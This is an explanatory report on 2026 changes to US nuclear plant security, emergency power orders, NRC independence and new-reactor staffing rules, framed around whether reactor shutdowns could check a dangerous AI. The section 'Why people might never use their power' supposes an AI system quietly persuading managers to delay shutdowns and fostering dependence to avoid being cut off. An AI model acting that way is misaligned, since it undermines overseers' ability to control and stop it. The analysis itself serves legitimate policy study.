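Relying on companies to investigate their own guards has failed before. In 2007, a guard at Peach Bottom filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The NRC had received a complaint about sleeping guards months earlier and passed it to the plant's owner, which found no evidence of a problem. After the video came out, the owner ended its contract with the security company Wackenhut and began employing its own guards.

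### The June 2026 proposal

On June 23, 2026, the NRC proposed rewriting the security rule itself. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the 253-page document an "omnibus" because it also covers drug testing, used-fuel storage and classified information, as well as the work-hour changes described earlier. The main changes for guards and site access are these:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
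|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten at all times | The company decides how many it needs |
| What security must prevent | Serious core damage and sabotage of used fuel | A radiation release above set dose limits |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Every year | Every three years |
| Credit checks on people with access | At the start and repeated later | At the start only |

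The plant would still have to hold at least one full mock attack every year. A company could also use technology in place of some existing requirements, including the requirement to keep a person in charge of security on site at all times. It would not have to ask the NRC first, but it would have to describe the alternative in its security plan and keep evidence that the technology worked.

In a press release (NRC, 2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The agency argues that modern sensors can detect intruders better than a person watching a floodlit fence, and that guard forces with mature training programs need fewer drills. It also wants rules that suit new reactor designs. Existing plants that comply with the current rule wouldn't have to change anything.

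In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says the proposed changes are simply meant to save companies money. The NRC estimates savings of $45 million to $52 million a year. Divided among 94 reactors, that is about half a million dollars each, or roughly the cost of staffing one guard position around the clock. The estimate suggests that the NRC doesn't expect most existing plants to dismiss their guard forces, though it may leave out savings from voluntary options.

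The Union of Concerned Scientists also says that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident. The dose limits support this, since the main limit for existing plants is 25 rem to a person at the site boundary over two hours, and the NRC estimated that nobody at Three Mile Island's boundary received more than 0.1 rem in the 1979 accident. The core was damaged, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Under the proposed rule, security could be considered to have successfully limited an attack with the same result.

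The NRC answers, correctly, that existing plants would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage. But their operators could also analyze the plants under the new standard and reduce security to match. The NRC asked for comments on how the change would affect existing plants.

### Could a plant rely on the police instead?

The Union of Concerned Scientists says the proposal would let owners "fire currently mandated armed response forces" and rely solely on local police. Proposed section 73.55(k)(5) does allow this, by letting a company "entirely rely on law enforcement or other offsite armed responders". The NRC explains that the option is open to both current and future plants.

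The press release leaves out the conditions, however. A company that wanted to rely entirely on outside responders would need the Commission's approval first. It would also have to:

- explain the responders' role in enough detail for the NRC to judge whether the plant would be safe
- delay attackers long enough for help to arrive and stop them
- have several layers of response, so that one failure wouldn't leave the plant undefended
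- plan for times when the police couldn't come
- give the responders information about the plant and offer them regular training
- include them in its tests of how well the plant's defenses work

These conditions would be hard for a large existing plant to meet because its barriers weren't designed to hold off attackers until police arrived from miles away. The NRC expects the proposed alternatives to suit mainly new designs with security built in, and very small reactors are the most likely candidates.

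Relying partly on outside responders could matter more for plants like Susquehanna. According to the NRC's explanation, only companies that rely solely on outside responders need its prior approval. A company could keep some of its own armed responders and count on police for the rest without prior approval. The other conditions would still apply, and inspectors could check the arrangement later, but they will have less time for security inspections.

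Lyman argues that police are a poor substitute because they have other emergencies to handle and lack the training and resources to fight a well-armed group. The proposal partly addresses the first problem by requiring a plan for when police are unavailable. It does less about the second, because the training and qualification rules for plant guards wouldn't apply to police officers. A company would have to offer them training, but the proposal doesn't require police departments to accept it.

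Using police would also change who controls the armed people at a plant, because guards answer to the licensee and police answer to a sheriff, a city or a state. A company in a dispute with its operators or the NRC would have fewer armed people under its direction. But it would still control the gates and access lists, and police would normally help it remove trespassers.

The NRC took comments on the proposal until July 27, 2026. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the agency had proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August, and had nearly finished proposing the wider set of changes by September 3. On October 2, SEJ's *A ‘Wholesale Revision’ Of US Nuclear Rules Is On The Table* (2026) still described the overall rewrite as a proposal. No final security rule is known to have followed, so plants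 must still keep at least ten armed responders on site. If the NRC adopts the rule as proposed, it will take effect 30 days after publication, and companies will have 180 days from publication to comply.

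## Federal powers and contracts that keep a reactor running

Several people outside a nuclear plant have the power to keep its reactors running, or a strong reason to want them running. In an emergency, the Energy Secretary can order power plants to generate electricity. The President appoints the NRC's commissioners and can probably dismiss them at will. Owners and customers lose money while a reactor is off, and households across the region may pay more for electricity.

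### The Energy Secretary's emergency power

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Secretary order "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as the Secretary thinks will best meet an emergency. The Secretary can use this authority in wartime or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, fuel or water, or "other causes".

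This wording covers almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). An order that would make a plant break environmental rules can last only 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. The Department of Energy's 1981 regulations told utilities to solve long-term shortages themselves.

The department used the power for 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026, and 23 of them were hurricanes, heat waves or other severe weather. Most orders were short. One in September 2023 let 17 Texas generating units exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

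In May 2025, the Department of Energy started using the power to stop owners from closing old plants. It ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia to stay open, then did the same for five more coal plants. The grid operators don't appear to have requested any of these orders, and none of the seven plants is nuclear. Eddystone is the Constellation plant whose capacity rights are going to Crane. The department justified keeping it open by citing a generation shortage in the PJM region, according to its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026).

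### The ruling on the Campbell plant

Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, had planned the closure for years and arranged replacement supplies. Michigan's utility regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Three states and several environmental groups challenged the order that kept the plant open.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* that the department had exceeded its authority. The judges considered the two subsections that precede section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily, and section 202(b) lets a state or utility ask FERC to order a connection. The judges concluded that Congress meant section 202(c) as a last resort. To use it, the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity that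 requires immediate action by the department itself rather than by the states.

The department issued a seventh Campbell order on November 13 anyway (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). States led by West Virginia had asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court has since rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). Cases about other plants are pending, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question.

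The ruling would be less of an obstacle if a large reactor stopped without warning. A planned retirement gives a state years to prepare, but losing both Susquehanna reactors during a cold snap could create the kind of immediate shortage the court described. The Secretary would most likely order other plants to generate more. Ordering the reactors to restart would raise a harder question.

### Could an emergency order override the NRC?

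No court is known to have decided whether a section 202(c) order can override an NRC order. The Energy Secretary's best argument is the section's broad wording. The Atomic Energy Act also makes nuclear plants that sell wholesale power across state lines subject to the Federal Power Act.

The NRC has better arguments than the Department of Energy. Section 271 of the Atomic Energy Act preserves other agencies' authority over electricity from nuclear plants but gives them no authority to control or restrict the NRC's activities. In 2015, Congress protected companies that break environmental rules to obey a section 202(c) order, but it did not extend similar protection to companies that break nuclear safety rules. The department might argue that limits on radioactive releases are environmental rules, but that argument would be hard to make about a rule requiring working emergency pumps or licensed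 operators.

The table shows how an order to keep generating would probably work in different situations.

| Situation | Likely result | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wants to close a safe, licensed reactor | The order might delay the closure if there is an immediate shortage | Disputed; the Campbell ruling limits it |
| An operator scrams the reactor for safety | The reactor stops, and the crew follows its normal procedures | Clear in practice |
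| A repair deadline in the technical specifications passes | The operators shut down unless the NRC allows more time | Fairly clear |
| The NRC has ordered the reactor to shut down | The reactor stays off | Probable, but no court has ruled |
| The owner has certified a permanent closure, as at Crane | The order doesn't restore permission to load fuel | Probable, but untested |

An order also can't make broken equipment work. When the Department of Energy ordered unit 1 of Colorado's Craig coal plant to stay available in December 2025, the unit was out of service because of a failed valve, which its owners had to repair first.

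In an electricity shortage, the Energy Secretary would be more likely to call the NRC than to defy it. When a company asks for more time to meet a license requirement during severe weather, the NRC's enforcement policy has long let the agency consider the need for the plant's electricity. An extension could keep a reactor running for a few more hours or days without anyone claiming to overrule the NRC. The agency would still have to judge the risk, but it would do so under pressure from the Energy Secretary.

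The Energy Secretary might also be able to use Section 202(c) to shut down a reactor. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department hasn't tested whether it can order a generator to reduce its output or stop. Any such order would have to address an electricity emergency.

### Data centers and emergency orders

AI is one of the administration's reasons for keeping power plants open. When President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, he cited growing demand from AI and data centers, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). In July 2025, the Department of Energy projected that US demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, half of it from data centers. In its low-supply scenario, demand exceeded supply for 817 hours a year, up from about 8.

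The department cautioned that the 817 hours weren't a forecast of blackouts, because grid managers wouldn't let demand grow that much without the supply to meet it. The figure is more useful as evidence that the grid couldn't support all the planned data centers. But as data centers use up the grid's spare capacity, the shutdown of a large reactor does more harm to everyone else.

Emergency orders can also take data centers off the grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would order backup generators at noncritical sites to run when other supplies were short. Seven grid operators obtained such orders during the winter storms of early 2026, and the Energy Department issued seven more that summer. It is unclear how much the generators ran. If PJM used such an order on Amazon's campus, the campus would switch from the grid to diesel and its computers would keep running.

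### Executive Order 14299

The White House's *Executive Order 14299* (2025), which the President signed on May 23, is about using new reactors for national security. Section 4(a) requires the Energy Secretary to start designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities" if they are located at Department of Energy sites or run in coordination with them. Their electricity supply, including any nuclear plant they need, then counts as "defense critical electric infrastructure".

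That term comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act. If the President declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack or physical attack on the grid, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures to protect this infrastructure for up to 15 days at a time. Such an order could apply to a reactor serving a designated data center.

To qualify, Amazon's Pennsylvania data centers would need a connection to a Department of Energy site. Being large or running important AI systems wouldn't be enough. A front-of-the-meter data center draws on the whole grid, so it would also be hard to say which plant it "needs". The order applies only as far as existing law allows, so it doesn't suspend a plant's NRC license or stop an operator from scramming a reactor. But NRC officials who wanted to shut down a plant after such a designation would have to explain why they were cutting off supply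 to something the government had called critical to defense.

### The President's influence over the NRC

The same day, the President signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) includes AI among the industries that nuclear energy can power. The order requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations while balancing safety against the economic and national security benefits of nuclear energy (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The agency must also set deadlines of 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may continue operating, according to Oklahoma's online summary, *Executive Order 14300*.

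The order leaves the NRC's legal power to shut down a plant intact, but its deadlines weaken the agency's ability to withhold permission by asking more questions, which is how Three Mile Island Unit 1 stayed shut down for so long. The deadlines would matter less for a license renewal, since the reactor can usually keep running during the review.

In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the President had removed him without cause. The 1974 law that created the NRC allows the President to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

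The Supreme Court has since made that protection very hard to defend. On June 29, 2026, it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in court, and that the President must be able to remove the people who run such an agency. The dissenters argued that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

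An article in the National Law Review treats the decision as already covering NRC commissioners, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled only on the trade commission and that similar protections elsewhere are now "on precarious legal footing". The same day it decided that case, the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. The NRC writes binding rules and decides license cases, so it looks much more like the trade commission than the Federal Reserve, and a commissioner dismissed today would probably lose in court.

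The Court left open whether the President can directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint. This affects shutdown orders because senior NRC staff have signed them without a vote by the commissioners. A President who disliked an order might not be able to fire the official who signed it, but could replace commissioners until a majority agreed to withdraw it. That would take time because the Senate has to confirm new commissioners. A court could also overturn a withdrawal that had no reasonable explanation.

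The earlier Executive Order 14215 gives the White House more control over the NRC's daily work. It requires independent agencies to send major regulations to the White House for review, and the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* has a section on that review. An order to shut down one plant isn't a regulation, so it wouldn't need this review. But the executive order also forbids officials to take a legal position that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. The Attorney General could therefore stop the NRC from arguing that the Atomic Energy Act covers danger from an AI system.

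A President alarmed by an AI system could use the same influence to press for a shutdown. Even an order with a weak legal basis could keep the plant offline for a while.

### A smaller role for the reactor safety committee

In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts that advises on reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the change would focus the experts where they were most useful. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it.

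*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, by Gayed (2026), who writes an investor newsletter, reports that the rule ends the committee's mandatory review of license renewals and that comments close on December 17. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections. It would affect Crane's renewal if Constellation applies in 2029 as planned.

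The change removes the committee's routine outside opinion on old plants, where the problems are often familiar ones such as cracks, corrosion and brittle steel. It doesn't reduce anyone's legal power to shut down a reactor, because the committee has no such power. The committee can still examine emerging safety issues once someone notices them.

### The arguments over these changes

The administration argues that slow regulation has held back nuclear power. According to Executive Order 14300, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Supporters can also argue that voters should be able to hold the President responsible for what regulators do, including the delays they cause.

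Critics worry that political pressure will affect safety decisions. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and moved regulation to the NRC and promotion to other federal offices. Executive Order 14300 again requires the regulator to give weight to the benefits of nuclear power. *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* is more positive and credits the NRC with moving quickly on licensing while working to preserve its independence.

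The administration's evidence is mostly about the NRC approving new reactors too slowly, and little of it is about whether the NRC shuts down existing reactors too readily. But the same commissioners oversee both kinds of decision, so the pressure to approve more reactors could also make them reluctant to order a shutdown.

The two sides in the dispute over section 202(c) disagree about reliability and cost. An Energy Department spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the emergency orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives, and that Campbell had supplied over 650 MW every day from January 21 to February 1, 2026. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represented some of the challengers, says in *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) that nobody needed Campbell's electricity at any point in the past year.

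Campbell ran during the storms, but that doesn't show there would have been blackouts without it. Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to Walton. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) calls the order unprecedented in several ways and describes disputes over who should pay. If the department ordered a struggling nuclear plant to stay open, electricity customers could face a similar bill.

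### Who loses money when a reactor stops

The department that issues these emergency orders also lends money for restarts. Its loan for Crane equals about 20 months of the revenue estimated earlier for the plant at full output. Constellation could repay it with income from its other reactors, but Holtec, which can borrow about $1.5 billion for Palisades, runs no other power reactor. The government therefore has more reason to worry about its money at Palisades, though the failure of any restart would embarrass the officials who promoted it.

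The penalties for failing to deliver electricity under the Amazon, Microsoft and Google contracts aren't known to be public. Long-term power contracts often excuse the supplier from delivering when a regulator orders a shutdown. Even if these contracts don't, a customer could claim damages but couldn't lawfully force the plant to run in violation of its license.

PJM's penalties are public. A plant that has sold capacity can owe a large sum if it fails to deliver during a grid emergency, so an owner has the most to lose from a reactor trip at those times. After a winter storm in December 2022, PJM charged power plants about $1.8 billion in penalties, though a settlement later cut the total by nearly a third.

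A nuclear plant shutdown also raises electricity costs across the region. After both reactors at San Onofre in California shut down in early 2012, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman estimated that generating electricity in the state cost about $350 million more over the following year. Gas plants replaced most of the lost output, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 9 million tons. Susquehanna is slightly larger than San Onofre was.

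PJM also bought about 6,600 MW less capacity than its target in its December 2025 auction for the year starting in June 2027, even though it paid the highest price its rules allowed. Losing Susquehanna for that year would increase the shortfall by more than a third. Commissioners considering a long shutdown would know that millions of people might face a greater risk of blackouts.

### Why people might never use their power

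These pressures support a broader objection to treating a nuclear plant as a check on AI. People who can cut off the electricity may never do so because they depend on the AI system, it persuades them not to, or they fear the consequences.

Suppose AI systems in Amazon's data centers help hospitals schedule treatment and banks process payments. An official who thought one of those systems was dangerous would also know that cutting it off could hurt people. The longer the hospitals and banks relied on it, the fewer of their staff would remember how to do the work without it.

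An AI system could influence a shutdown decision without lying to or threatening anyone, which could make its influence hard to recognize. It could produce a convincing analysis showing that a repair could wait another month, and a busy manager might accept it. Nothing suggests that this has happened. But Constellation already uses Google's AI agents, and engineers who use AI for more of their evaluations will have fewer independent calculations to check the AI's work against.

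Concern about cost has influenced an NRC shutdown decision before. In the fall of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31 so that workers could look for cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to reduce the company's costs.

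### A duty to shut down for safety

One reply is that operators don't have to judge the AI, because they already have a duty to shut down an unsafe reactor. If the water level falls too low, they scram the reactor whether the data center is scheduling operations or designing weapons. Automatic systems do the same. The reactor would therefore stop in those conditions even if an AI company had convinced every operator that its system was harmless.

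This duty also comes up regularly, because US reactors trip unexpectedly dozens of times a year. The legal protection for operators who act for safety should make them less afraid of the consequences. The NRC has also sometimes accepted very large costs, as the 1979 orders and the Peach Bottom shutdown show.

The reply fails when the AI is dangerous but the reactor is safe. The operators have no duty to shut the reactor down and could be prosecuted if they did. The NRC would probably lack the authority to order a shutdown. The reactor might trip at the right moment, but the company would restart it once the fault was fixed, even if the AI was still dangerous.

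The duty is also weaker when people have time to debate it. A scram limit is a number, but people have to judge whether a worn pump still counts as working or whether a possible crack can wait six weeks. They can get these judgments wrong under pressure, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. An AI tool that influenced such a judgment could delay a shutdown even if nobody was thinking about AI risk.

Officials who fear losing a region's electricity, or who depend on AI, could also change the rules to allow more time for repairs or require fewer inspections. Operators would then shut reactors down less often while still following their procedures.

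Lawmakers could create a similar duty for dangerous AI by requiring a data center to stop particular computations after a specified test result or a finding by a named agency. That duty would suit the data center's owner much better than a reactor crew, because the owner can stop a computation without taking electricity from anyone else. Someone would still have to judge whether the AI had met the condition, so persuasion and fear of the cost could also affect that decision.

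## New reactors with fewer operators or a different regulator

A company building a new reactor can now choose rules that let it propose its own staffing instead of meeting the NRC's fixed minimum, and the operators might work off-site. Some planned reactors won't have an NRC license, because the Department of Energy or the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) authorizes them instead.

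| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional rules for new commercial reactors of any type | Final; published March 30, 2026 |
| Rule on reusing test data | NRC reviews of designs that the Energy or War Department has already authorized | Final; approved October 22, 2026 |
| Part 57 | Faster licensing for very small reactors and others with similarly low risks | Proposed May 1, 2026 |

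Congress had given the NRC until the end of 2027 to finish Part 53, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Companies can still apply under the older rules, and existing plants keep their current crews.

The NRC proposed Part 57 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Executive Order 14300 set a November 23, 2026 deadline for the final version. By September the NRC planned to publish it on January 26, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

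### The two classes of plant in Part 53

Part 53 classifies plants by whether they need people to keep an accident under control. A plant whose design does this without people is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", and any other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*.

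The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five things a company must show to qualify for the self-reliant class:

- The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria for accidents without relying on anyone to act.
- The company's risk assessment reaches the same result for the events it analyzes.
- None of the functions needed for safety depends on a person.
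- No credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and nobody has to work them by hand when equipment fails.
- The extra layers of protection don't depend on important human actions either.

The NRC decides whether a design qualifies when it approves the plant's operating license, and the company must make sure the plant continues to meet these conditions afterward.

Today's large reactors would fail the fourth condition. A self-reliant design has to withstand mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island unit 2, where the operators cut back the emergency cooling. A designer can meet the condition with physical properties, such as fuel that slows the chain reaction as it heats up, or with equipment that stops staff from turning off a safety system.

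### What a generally licensed operator must be able to do

Interaction-dependent plants still need operators and senior operators with individual NRC licenses. At a self-reliant plant, generally licensed reactor operators work the controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the general license automatically covers anyone whose job may involve working the controls, provided they follow the license's conditions.

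Generally licensed reactor operators must be qualified to start a reactor shutdown, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*. They must be able to interpret the reactor's readings, judge whether equipment counts as working, follow the technical specifications, direct maintenance staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. This gives them much of a senior operator's responsibility, even though the plant is supposed to survive an accident if they do nothing.

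The company trains and tests its generally licensed reactor operators itself. The NRC approves the training and exam programs and can send someone to watch an exam, but it doesn't grade the candidates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*. The company sends the NRC a list of its operators once a year. The NRC can suspend the general license for one person without affecting the others.

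This gives the employer more power over who runs the reactor. A company can add an operator without waiting for the NRC to examine and license that person, and can excuse someone from parts of the exam if its approved program allows it. The general license also covers every plant where the operator is employed. A company with ten identical reactors could train one group to run all of them, which it can't easily do with the individual licenses at its older plants.

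### Whether the operator has to be on site

The Part 53 sections on generally licensed operators don't require them to be on site. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to have enough of these operators to monitor a fueled reactor continually, with someone responsible for the plant at all times. The design must let the operators begin a shutdown immediately "from their location".

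The rule could allow a remote control room, but a company that wanted one would still need the NRC to approve its staffing plan and would have to show that staff could reach equipment that needed attention.

The table compares Part 53 with the requirements for existing plants.

| Requirement | Existing plants | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor running | 2 senior operators, 2 licensed operators | Number in the NRC-approved plan | Enough generally licensed operators to monitor it continually |
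| Two reactors running from one control room | 2 senior operators, 3 licensed operators | Number in the plan | Enough to monitor both; no fixed number |
| One-reactor plant, reactor stopped but fueled | 1 senior operator, 1 licensed operator | The plan must cover this too | Continual monitoring |
| Where they work | A senior operator in the control room and a licensed person at the controls | The plan describes each position | Anywhere the NRC approves, if they can shut the reactor down from there |
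| Engineering advice | An engineer advises the shift | An engineer must be available to the shift | An engineer must be available to the shift |
| Supervising fuel handling | Senior operator | Senior operator | Generally licensed operator |
| Approving a departure from the license in an emergency | Senior operator | Senior operator | Generally licensed operator |

A company using Part 53 must support its staffing plan with evidence. For an interaction-dependent plant, the evidence includes studies of what the crew would have to do and whether the proposed number of people could do it. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must follow it until the plant closes for good and the fuel is out of the reactor.

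If one generally licensed operator at a time is enough, a company needs far fewer people than Crane, which needs at least 14. There are 168 hours in a week, so at an average of 54 hours each, four people could monitor the reactor indefinitely.

Under Part 53, any one of the four operators could still stop a self-reliant reactor immediately, but it would be harder for them to keep it off. Although they could organize a walkout more easily than a large crew could, the company would need only four replacements and might already employ them at an identical plant.

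### When a data center's software asks for more power

In Part 53, load following means a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals. The NRC says its existing rules don't permit this, so operators at today's plants make the changes themselves. Operators at the Columbia plant in Washington State, for example, have done so when hydroelectric dams were producing plenty of electricity.

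Part 53 allows the automatic version if something or someone can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safety, or that the plant's equipment can't meet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* gives three options:

- an automatic protection system that acts earlier than the plant's safety analysis requires
- an automated control system
- an operator with the appropriate license

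A plant needs only one of these options, so a machine can decide without anyone reviewing the request. For example, if the safety analysis assumes that a reactor trips at 110% power, the first option might have the protection system act at 105%.

The rule doesn't mention data centers, but its definition would cover a signal from one. Suppose a self-reliant reactor that can produce up to 50 MW supplies a data center directly. The reactor is producing 30 MW when the data center starts training a new AI model, and the data center's software requests 45 MW. The automated control system checks the request against the plant's limits and accepts it.

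If the reactor can raise its output by 1 MW a minute, the change takes 15 minutes. The data center needs another source in the meantime, or has to start the work gradually. If it starts at full speed, it needs about 1.9 megawatt-hours from batteries or the grid:

½ × 15 MW × 0.25 hours ≈ 1.9 MWh

The control system would handle other requests differently.

| What the software asks for | State of the plant | What the control system does |
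|---|---|---|
| 45 MW | Normal | Raises the output at the permitted rate |
| 60 MW | Normal | Refuses to go above 50 MW |
| 45 MW | A pump is out of service, which limits output to 35 MW | Refuses to go above 35 MW, leaving the data center 10 MW short |
| Repeated jumps between 20 and 50 MW | Normal | Refuses changes faster than the permitted rate |

The last case could be common because AI training's power use can rise and fall within seconds. Batteries are better suited to these swings than a reactor is.

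None of these refusals depends on what the data center does with the electricity. The control system processes a request for 45 MW the same way whether the power will be used to design a vaccine or a weapon. An operator could be told the purpose, but the rule bases refusal on safety and the condition of the plant. An operator who refused because of the AI system's purpose would have the same legal problem as one who scrammed a safe reactor at Susquehanna.

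These provisions also don't allow the software to force the reactor to keep running. The design must still let a licensed operator shut the reactor down immediately, even if the data center needs full power.

### What the microreactor proposal adds

Part 57 would cover microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and other reactors with similar risks. Possible sites include military bases and remote communities. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) also lists data centers among the intended uses.

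To qualify, a design would have to keep the radiation dose to anyone off site within 1 rem in an accident and contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined. A large reactor holds roughly ten times as much. The NRC expects to issue an operating license within six to 12 months of accepting a complete application. It assumed 2,235 applicants over 40 years when it estimated the rule's costs and benefits.

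The proposal defines two classes of plant. Generally licensed operators could run an "operator-independent" plant, which needs no operator actions to stay within the 1-rem limit. An "operator-dependent" plant does need such actions, so its operators would have individual licenses.

This test is simpler than the one in Part 53. It depends on whether the plant needs an operator to do something right, not on whether an operator's mistake could push the plant over the limit. Other parts of the proposal, such as the requirements for control room design, address mistakes, but possible mistakes wouldn't by themselves put a plant in the operator-dependent class.

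The staffing plans differ too. Part 53 requires enough generally licensed operators to monitor the reactor continually. Part 57 would require a plan to show that there are enough people to maintain the plant's safety functions, but it would not specify continual monitoring. The NRC could still require continual monitoring when approving a particular plan, though it expects that at some plants "very long periods" might pass before anyone had to adjust the reactor by hand.

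### Remote and autonomous operation

Part 57 would let a company propose to run a reactor from off site or have it run autonomously. In an autonomous plant, machines would carry out normal operations and safety functions without an operator directing each step. POWER Magazine reports that the rule could also let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors.

Some details of the proposal show that the NRC is planning for sites with nobody there. Companies using more highly enriched fuel at such sites would have to check it at least every six months. Work-hour limits could apply to people in remote control rooms, and supervisors could assess a tired employee by video if a trained person was with the employee.

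However, the NRC hasn't decided whether to allow remote and autonomous operation, which it calls "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry and the NRC". It asked the public whether it should and what further requirements such operation would need.

The proposal would still require operators to be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. One person overseeing ten 20 MW reactors that supply a data center might be able to turn off 200 MW from a single desk. Today, a control room operator would not normally have authority over reactors at several sites.

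A remote operator depends on a communications link that must carry commands into the plant, unlike the one-way links at many existing plants. An attacker could therefore try to send false commands or block a real one. A designer could make the reactor shut itself down whenever it lost contact, but the proposed requirements for operators and controls don't specify this.

Cybersecurity requirements would depend on how much harm an attack could cause. If the NRC counted only harm from radiation, a reactor with a small, well-protected core might need only fairly light cybersecurity. An attack that stopped an operator from cutting power to a dangerous data center could then receive too little attention.

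### Security and inspections at small reactors

The NRC also doesn't expect to station full-time resident inspectors at plants under the proposed Part 57, and would rely on targeted inspections instead. It would keep the same legal power to order a shutdown, but would have fewer chances to notice a problem that justified one.

Security requirements would depend on the harm an attack could cause. A company wouldn't have to defend a plant against sabotage if it could show that the radiation dose would stay below set limits even if nobody responded. It would still have to protect the nuclear material from theft. Other plants would need to detect and stop attackers, but the rule would set no minimum number of armed responders, and companies could rely on responders from outside the plant. The June 2026 security proposal would apply a similar approach to larger plants.

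Part 57 plants would also have no force-on-force exercises. The NRC argues that these mock attacks aren't an appropriate test for reactors with such small potential consequences. That may be reasonable for radiation risk, but an intruder who damaged the generator could still cut power to a data center that depends on the reactor.

### The argument over safety

One argument for smaller crews is that small reactors give off little heat after they shut down. An hour after a scram, a microreactor that produces 30 MW of heat at full power would give off only about 0.32 MW of decay heat, roughly a hundredth as much as a large reactor. In some designs, that heat can pass through the reactor's walls into the surrounding air or ground without a pump, so an operator may have little to do.

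A small reactor also contains less radioactive material that could escape. Some designs use fuel particles with ceramic coatings that hold in most fission products at high temperatures. Mike King, the NRC's executive director of operations, says in Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* that microreactors have "a much lower risk profile for the public". Several developers have said they plan to apply under Part 57.

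The NRC supports its approach with experience from research reactors, which operate at universities and national laboratories, sometimes in densely populated areas. People at its public meetings argued that a microreactor with similarly small accident consequences should face similar rules. Some wanted to drop the limit on nuclear material and keep only the 1-rem limit. Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a single construction permit could cover many sites, including some within population centers.

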